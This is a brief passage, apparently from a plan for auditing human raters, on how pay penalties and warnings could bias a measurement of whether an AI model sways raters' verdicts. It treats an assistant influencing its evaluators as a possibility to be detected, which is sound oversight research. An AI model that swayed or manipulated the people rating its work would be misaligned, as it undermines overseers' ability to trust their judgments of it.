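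If raters lose pay for failing, they may start rejecting anything doubtful, which would raise the catch rate but make their verdicts worse. This would show up in their verdicts on the unaltered reports, but it is better to use the results to change the process than to punish individuals.

A general warning could still make raters more suspicious of the assistant than usual, so the audit would underestimate the assistant's influence. A large lean effect despite the warning would therefore be strong evidence that the assistant sways raters, but a small effect would be weaker evidence that it doesn't.
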